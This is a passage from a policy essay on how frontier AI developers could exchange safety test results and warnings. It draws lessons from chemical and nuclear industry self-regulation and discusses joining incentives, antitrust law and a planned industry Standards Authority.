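The limit for arsenic is one pound and for isopropyl alcohol 5,000 pounds, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. King and Lenox then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and the type of chemicals it made. The gap between actual and predicted emissions, on a standardised scale, showed how dirty a plant was for its size and sector. A company's relative improvement was the amount by which this gap shrank in a year, averaged over its plants. The table gives the estimated effect of membership on relative improvement:

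| Comparison | Effect of membership | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Member and non-member companies | −0.045 | 0.014 |
| Member and non-member plants | −0.021 | 0.008 |
| Each company with itself over time | −0.070 | 0.040 |
| Each plant with itself over time | −0.009 | 0.021 |

A negative number means that members improved more slowly. Chance alone would rarely produce an estimate more than about twice its standard error, so the differences between members and non-members are probably real. The company figure is modest, about a ninth of the typical variation in yearly improvement. The comparisons of companies and plants with themselves rule out fixed differences between them as the cause, but they rely only on the few that joined or left after 1990, and neither result is statistically significant. The study therefore provides no evidence that membership helped, and only weak evidence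 that it did harm.

Total emissions across the industry fell by nearly half. After 1990, non-members increased their yearly rate of reduction by about 11 percentage points, while members increased theirs by about 2. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have drawn public attention to companies outside it.

They also suggest that membership let heavy polluters look responsible and then feel less pressure to improve. Companies with high emissions for their size and sector were more likely to be members. Another possible explanation is that members reported their emissions more fully, which may have made them look dirtier than they were and left them fewer easy cuts to make. The study did not measure accidents or worker safety, which the codes also covered.

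Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified collective action problems in the design of Responsible Care. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, drew on further studies of the programme and discussed the same problems: poor performers join, members shirk work that nobody can see, and companies outside the programme benefit from the better reputation without contributing.

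The association later made the programme stricter. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry's reply that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. Basta, writing in the trade press, describes compulsory compliance and audits. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King says that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox helped the programme improve. The 2000 study's data end in 1996, so it can't show whether outside certification reduced pollution.

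### Comparing the three cases

| | Chemical trial inspections | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms taking part | A few plants in each country | Every American nuclear utility | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 companies |
| Who checked | Mostly the host's own government | INPO staff and people from other utilities | The companies themselves |
| What one firm's failure cost the others | Reputation | Reputation and extra premiums | Reputation |
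| Penalties | None in the trials | Low grades, dearer insurance, possible action by the NRC | Expulsion, never used |

King and Lenox propose that industry programmes may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the result. The contrast between INPO and Responsible Care fits this idea but can't confirm it. INPO had fewer members, outside checks, shared liability and a strong regulator, and its members competed less because governments regulated the electricity market. Responsible Care differed on all these points, so two cases can't show which of them mattered most, or whether INPO would have worked without one of them.

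Researchers also judged the programmes by different results, using shutdowns and accidents for INPO and toxic emissions for Responsible Care. The chemical trials contributed to a treaty and had no performance record of their own to improve. The treaty was already under negotiation when the trials began, so companies expected compulsory inspections whether or not they volunteered. That expectation may explain their cooperation better than managed access does.

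Like nuclear utilities, frontier AI developers are few and share a reputation that one disaster could ruin. But they compete much harder than the utilities do, and no law like the Price-Anderson Act makes them pay for one another's accidents. The standards body that AI companies are planning could adopt INPO's visits and grades, but only legislators could add shared liability or a regulator with the power to halt a developer's operations, as the nuclear regulator can close a plant.

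Even those conditions may not be enough to attract newcomers. By April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a US government pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers, though some of the others said they might join later. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Gallier that new developers want to protect their intellectual property, and that INPO is preparing nondisclosure agreements with some of them. They may also see little to gain from sharing experience, since most have never built a reactor.

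## Organising an exchange among many AI developers

The United States and the Soviet Union needed only one agreement to measure each other's nuclear tests. Ten AI developers that wanted to test and warn one another in pairs would need 45. Each of n developers can pair with n − 1 others, and dividing by two avoids counting every pair twice:

pairs = n(n − 1) / 2

If the developers set up a central body instead, each signs one agreement with it.

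| Developers | Agreements in pairs | Agreements with a central body |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 |
| 20 | 190 | 20 |

If ten developers exchange information through agreements between pairs, an eleventh would have to negotiate ten new agreements to join, compared with one if a central body ran the exchange. Testing in pairs also takes more work, because each developer tests all the others. Ten developers would run 90 sets of tests on one generation of models, and each would have to host nine visiting teams. A central body could test each model once.

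### Secrets and influence at the centre

A central body also reduces the number of people who know each secret. Suppose a developer shares a secret with nine competitors, each of which has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it in a year. The chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.98^9, or about 17 per cent. If the developer shares it only with a central body that is equally careful, the chance is 2 per cent.

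However, one break-in at the central body could expose all ten developers, which makes the body a more attractive target. Its best protection is to hold as little information as possible. Its staff could test models on the developers' own premises or in secure enclaves, then keep the results and delete the rest.

Influence is harder to spread out, because whoever runs the central body decides which dangers to test for, what counts as a pass and who is qualified to judge. If three companies each pay 27 per cent of the body's budget, any of them can threaten to leave and take that share with it. The members could reduce this risk by setting dues with a formula, paying them several years in advance and giving people from outside the industry a majority on the board.

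### Why joining depends on who else joins

A developer can benefit from other companies' safety work without sharing its own. Suppose ten developers could join an exchange, and each one that joins makes an industry-wide disaster less likely, which is worth 1 to every developer, including those that stay out. A developer that joins also loses 4 in staff time and exposed secrets, so joining leaves it 3 worse off however many others have joined. If all ten reason this way, nobody joins and everyone gets 0, although each would get 10 − 4 = 6 if they all joined.

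The exchange can change this by reserving some benefits for members. Suppose each member receives warnings and test methods worth 0.5 from every other member. If k other developers have joined, the gain from joining is:

1 + 0.5k − 4 = 0.5k − 3

If customers also prefer to buy from members, and this is worth 2, the gain rises to 0.5k − 1.

| Other members | Gain with no members-only benefits | Gain with warnings for members | Gain with warnings and customers' preference |
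|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −3 | −1 |
| 2 | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 | −3 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

If warnings are the only benefit of membership, a developer gains only when more than six others have joined, so three founders would each lose by staying in. Three founders would break even if customers also preferred members, and every later member would gain.

This changes if membership makes companies more cautious. Suppose members hold back risky models, and a developer outside the exchange wins customers worth 0.7 from each of the k members. It would lose this advantage by joining, so its gain from joining becomes −1 − 0.2k, and staying out becomes more attractive as the exchange grows. An exchange without binding limits has less of this problem than an agreed pause, because members can still release a model whenever they like. The problem remains to the extent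 that members hold back models because of what they learn.

Developers already join some initiatives and not others. Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, but both belong to the Frontier Model Forum and signed the White House Accord. Customers could make membership in an exchange more valuable by asking for it in their contracts. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, already advises businesses to review their contracts with AI developers for new safety and reporting duties (*United States*). Laws can also reduce the advantage of staying out by requiring some of the same work anyway. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

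### Leaders, followers and newcomers

Some members of an exchange will have more valuable secrets than others. If one developer is a year ahead, a follower may learn from its tests which abilities to expect next and how to draw them out, while the leader learns little from the follower's tests. A rule that everyone shares the same documents would therefore favour followers. The central body could instead keep the most revealing methods to itself, test every model with them and tell each developer only its own results. Urgent warnings could still go to everyone. The leader may accept this arrangement because a careless follower could cause a disaster that damages the whole industry.

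The membership will also change. A membership rule based on spending could miss a company that trained a powerful model cheaply, so a threshold based on models' measured abilities would work better, provided someone measures them regularly. A company that leaves will still know what it learned, but its contract can require it to give notice before leaving and to keep the information secret afterwards. If an outsider buys a member, the contract can require the buyer to either join the exchange or destroy the shared material. Members will find it much easier to agree on these terms before they know which company will be for sale.

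### Openly released models

Some developers let anyone download their models' weights, so outsiders can test the models without permission. This makes testing easier to organise in an exchange. But the developer can't withdraw a released model if a tester finds a serious fault, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Warning others about a fault after release may therefore help attackers as much as defenders.

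Developers of open models need to exchange results before they publish the weights. Testers should also try to remove the safeguards, because some users will. An open developer might reasonably object if closed models face an easier test. The exchange could address this by assessing how much harm people could do with each model in the form they receive it. A closed developer would then have to show that its filters and account checks work.

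### Developers under rival governments

Chinese developers have little reason to send their secrets to a body in Washington, or American developers to one in Beijing, because the host government might order the staff to hand them over. Chinese commentators also doubt that American companies want Chinese developers to take part. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes the state newspaper *China Daily*, which called the proposed cooperation on the pace of development a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". Amodei had given them grounds for suspicion by writing in his essay that he wanted to slow China's progress.

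Two central bodies could work better than one. If five American and five Chinese developers each had an agreement with a body in their own country, and the two bodies had one with each other, the exchange would need eleven agreements. The bodies could share test methods and summaries of results while each kept its developers' secrets in its own country. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considers a related arrangement, in which American and Chinese institutes would help set international standards together. It compares this with a group limited to countries that signed a 2024 declaration in Seoul, and with one open to the whole world.

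A summary from the other country's institute is weaker evidence than a test by one's own institute. The two institutes could first run the same tests on an open model to see whether they get the same results.

### Investors, customers and lawsuits

Disclosures meant for safety experts also reach investors, customers and lawyers. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing models without necessary safeguards. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that the state's attorney general based the suit partly on the Hugging Face attack. Developers may conclude that disclosing less is safer, although a victim would have discovered that attack anyway.

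A developer's share price does not always fall when it announces a delay in training. On 30 November, weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next frontier model until January. The shares rose about 9 per cent that day, Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. Share prices move for many reasons, so one day's rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay.

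Someone who learns of a serious fault early could also profit by trading shares. An exchange can publish everyone's results on the same day and forbid recipients to trade. It should also publish how many tests each model took. If one developer reports 20 faults from 10,000 tests and another reports 2 from 100, the first looks worse in a headline, but its failure rate is a tenth of the second's.

### Competition law

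Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, restricts what rival companies may agree to do. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If two developers share a way of testing whether a model helps people make weapons, each still decides for itself what to build, when to release it and what to charge. But an agreement to delay their next models until June would make customers wait longer for them than they would under competition.

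*AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that an agreement to slow development could count as a restriction on output or innovation. The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’* compares two groups of four carmakers. In the first, each company independently decides to add a safety feature before building its next car. In the second, the companies agree not to make faster cars for several years.

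Test results for unreleased models are less clear-cut because they may reveal how good a competitor's next product is and when it will go on sale, which could help companies coordinate without an agreement. A central body can avoid most of this danger by not sharing such results with other members. It also must not shut out rivals unfairly, for example by asking members to refuse to do business with any developer that has not passed its tests.

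#### What American officials have said

In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, which enforce federal antitrust law, published a joint statement on cybersecurity, described in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. They considered companies unlikely to break the law by sharing properly designed technical information about attacks and defences, which they distinguished from sharing prices, costs, output or business plans. Mondaq considers the statement a useful model for sharing AI vulnerabilities, but says it doesn't necessarily settle questions about the pace of development or the timing of releases.

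Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, alluded to this statement in 2026 and offered to meet any AI laboratory with a concern. Companies can also ask the department to review a specific plan and say whether it would challenge it. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, said that legitimate cooperation on safety and security needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

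FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was more hostile. Speaking for himself, he said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He feared the regulations would keep new competitors out. His objection is to the exemption and the barriers to entry, so it doesn't count against a simple exchange of test methods.

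#### Whether the companies need a waiver

Amodei wrote in September that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, disagreed, saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been working together on safety for several weeks and did not need a waiver to talk about it. Altman also said that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

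The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Lehane was talking about safety discussions, while Amodei also wanted rivals to coordinate a slower pace. Lehane's claim is convincing for shared test methods and warnings, but it would not cover an agreement to slow down. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026) dismiss the request as a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, says he thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

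The companies also have to consider private lawsuits. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California on behalf of subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which reduced the value of the subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). As evidence, they cite the executives' public support for Amodei's essay on the day he published it, and the July letter "Pacing the Frontier". Supportive posts are weaker evidence of an agreement than a contract or a shared timetable.

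The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). In November Amodei did both, delaying Anthropic's own model and proposing a law that would make every developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one.

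The White House Accord says that its signatories will "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* suggests this might work as the waiver Amodei wanted. The Accord may well make federal officials less likely to object to the meetings, but it has no legal force, so it can't prevent customers from suing.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since made a proposal that falls on both sides of the legal line. In November he suggested that developers use perplexity as a common measure of their models' ability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the text has N tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model gives each correct token i the probability p_i, then:

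perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p_i)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one half, the perplexity falls to 2. Developers can compare perplexity scores only if they use the same text and divide it into tokens in the same way. Even then, perplexity measures general ability, and a low score doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

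Sharing perplexity scores would be a technical exchange, though scores for unreleased models could reveal commercial plans. Pachocki also proposed that developers commit to common limits, based partly on perplexity, until they can better understand and monitor their models. These limits would be a collective restriction on development, which the subscribers say the law forbids.

#### The European rules

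European law makes a similar distinction. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, unless their benefits meet strict conditions. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors say that setting a standard normally causes no problem if anyone may take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow the standard, and everyone can use it on fair terms.

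A case about diesel cars shows how the Commission separates technical cooperation from collusion. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the agreement. The Commission did not object to some of the companies' other joint work, such as a standard filler neck for the cleaning-fluid tank.

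AI developers could probably share a test format with as little legal risk as the carmakers faced in using a common filler neck. Agreeing to limit their models' abilities would be riskier, although the comparison isn't exact, since the carmakers' agreement made their cars dirtier and the developers would be trying to make their models safer. Neither the case nor the guidelines deal with AI safety.

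### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own central body. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 called for an American organisation to test the most powerful models before release. The three companies were discussing it before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

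Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers. FINRA is a private organisation, but the law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the public to join it. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it and approves most of its rules. FINRA can fine its members and bar people from the industry.

The AI companies first wanted a body with federal oversight too. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The companies then decided to go ahead without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (24 September).

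A Chinese summary of that story, by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives more detail. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the government's plan. The White House told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before it took any further part. The planned Authority would:

- support tests by outsiders before developers release their models
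- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- specify how laboratories should carry out their existing voluntary promises
- certify independent auditors

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing, but some members thought it might lack the resources. It was also unclear who could join. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to face assessment in the first round, though the standards could later apply to them if their models became capable enough.

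Funding is also unsettled. Hassabis had written that it would need to be "substantial" and come mostly from industry, to pay for experts and large-scale testing. Stan notes that the companies had not set out any enforcement powers. Without compulsory membership or a government agency behind it, the Authority would be a private body like FINRA but lack most of FINRA's power.

People under discussion for senior posts included Condoleezza Rice, the former US secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet contacted some of these people. If Barnes became an adviser, she would have to stay out of some decisions, because the body certifies auditors and might certify METR,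 which she runs.

The best evidence of the plan's progress is OpenAI's statement of 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information reported that the companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. These reports describe preparations and do not show that the Authority has begun work.

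### Whether incumbents would write rules for their rivals

The case for the Authority is that it could start sooner than a government regulator and pay for the experts it needs. Congress has not passed a federal law on frontier AI, and CAISI's budget is small. A common set of tests would let people compare developers more fairly than they could in the 2025 exercise. Certifying auditors might also stop a developer from choosing an incompetent one, although the Authority's founders would still influence who qualified.

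Smaller competitors suspect the founders' motives. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but asked "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". The French company Mistral said that some established companies were promoting regulation that would favour them over competitors.

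A rule can have this effect even if nobody intends it. If the Authority required a $10 million test before each major release, a company that spends $5 billion training a model would pay an extra 0.2 per cent, while one that spends $20 million would pay an extra 50 per cent. The smaller company might have to sell its model to a larger company or give up.

The founders can reply that their own models would be assessed first, so they would bear the early burden. This is a fair point about the first round, but it doesn't address the threshold, which the founders would help set and could later apply to others. They can also point out that Cohere and Mistral gain commercially if the rules are stricter for frontier developers than for them. But both companies signed the Paris Call, which includes independent evaluation, so they don't seem to oppose testing itself.

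A more open process would answer much of the criticism. The American National Standards Institute's announcement *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invites companies, governments, academics and civil society to help develop a framework for frontier AI risks by consensus. The Authority could adopt standards written this way instead of writing its own. It could also give smaller developers free tests and let any company appeal to someone with no stake in the outcome. But reaching consensus is slow, and large companies can afford to send more people to the meetings.

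Other critics think any industry-run body would be too weak. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. This is a serious concern about the Authority, which has no announced enforcement powers.

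### Three designs compared

Developers can exchange information in pairs, through an industry body or through a government institute:

| | Pairs of developers | Industry body | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements for ten developers | 45 | 10 | 10 |
| Who sees the secrets | Competitors | The body's staff | Public officials |
| Who pays | Each pair | Mostly the members | Mostly taxpayers |
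| Power over developers that stay out | None | Little, unless customers or the law require membership | Considerable, if the law provides it |
| Main risk under competition law | Rivals learn one another's plans | Large members exclude small ones | Low, if results go only to the institute |
| Other main danger | The tester uses what it learns | The largest payers shape the rules | Political pressure or too little money |
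| Example | The 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI exercise | The planned Standards Authority | CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute |

Exchanges between pairs of companies suit a few developers that want to start quickly or need to warn each other about one urgent fault. They work less well for testing unreleased models, because the tester is building a competing product. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, argues in The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust* that countries can't rely on "ad hoc arrangements" for sharing information and reporting incidents. His argument is stronger when more than a handful of parties take part, because each pair needs its own agreement.

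An industry body is well suited to developing test formats and incident forms, which require technical knowledge but little confidential information. It is less suited to judging whether its founders' unreleased models are safe, because a strict verdict would hurt the companies that fund the body.

A government institute could make that judgement with fewer commercial conflicts, and legislators could require every developer to cooperate. In June, OpenAI published a plan for federal regulation that would make a strengthened CAISI the government's leading institution for AI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* also backs Appia, an effort to write open specifications that outside assessors can use. With common specifications, one country's institute could use another's results without repeating every test.

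Officials also have interests of their own. A government may want a dangerous ability for its own military or spies, or may press its institute to pass a model from a national champion. Foreign developers would worry about both. An international institute would ease this worry, but the American government has shown little enthusiasm for one. Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, told a conference in Singapore in October that countries could not hand cybersecurity over to slow-moving international institutions.

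An industry body could write the formats, national institutes could test unreleased models, and companies could warn one another directly when a delay of hours would matter. This division of work would cost more than a single body, and the institutes would need far larger budgets. Hassabis is probably right that much of the money has to come from industry, but the industry doesn't have to control how it is spent. American drug companies, for example, pay fees that fund a large part of the government's reviews of their new medicines.
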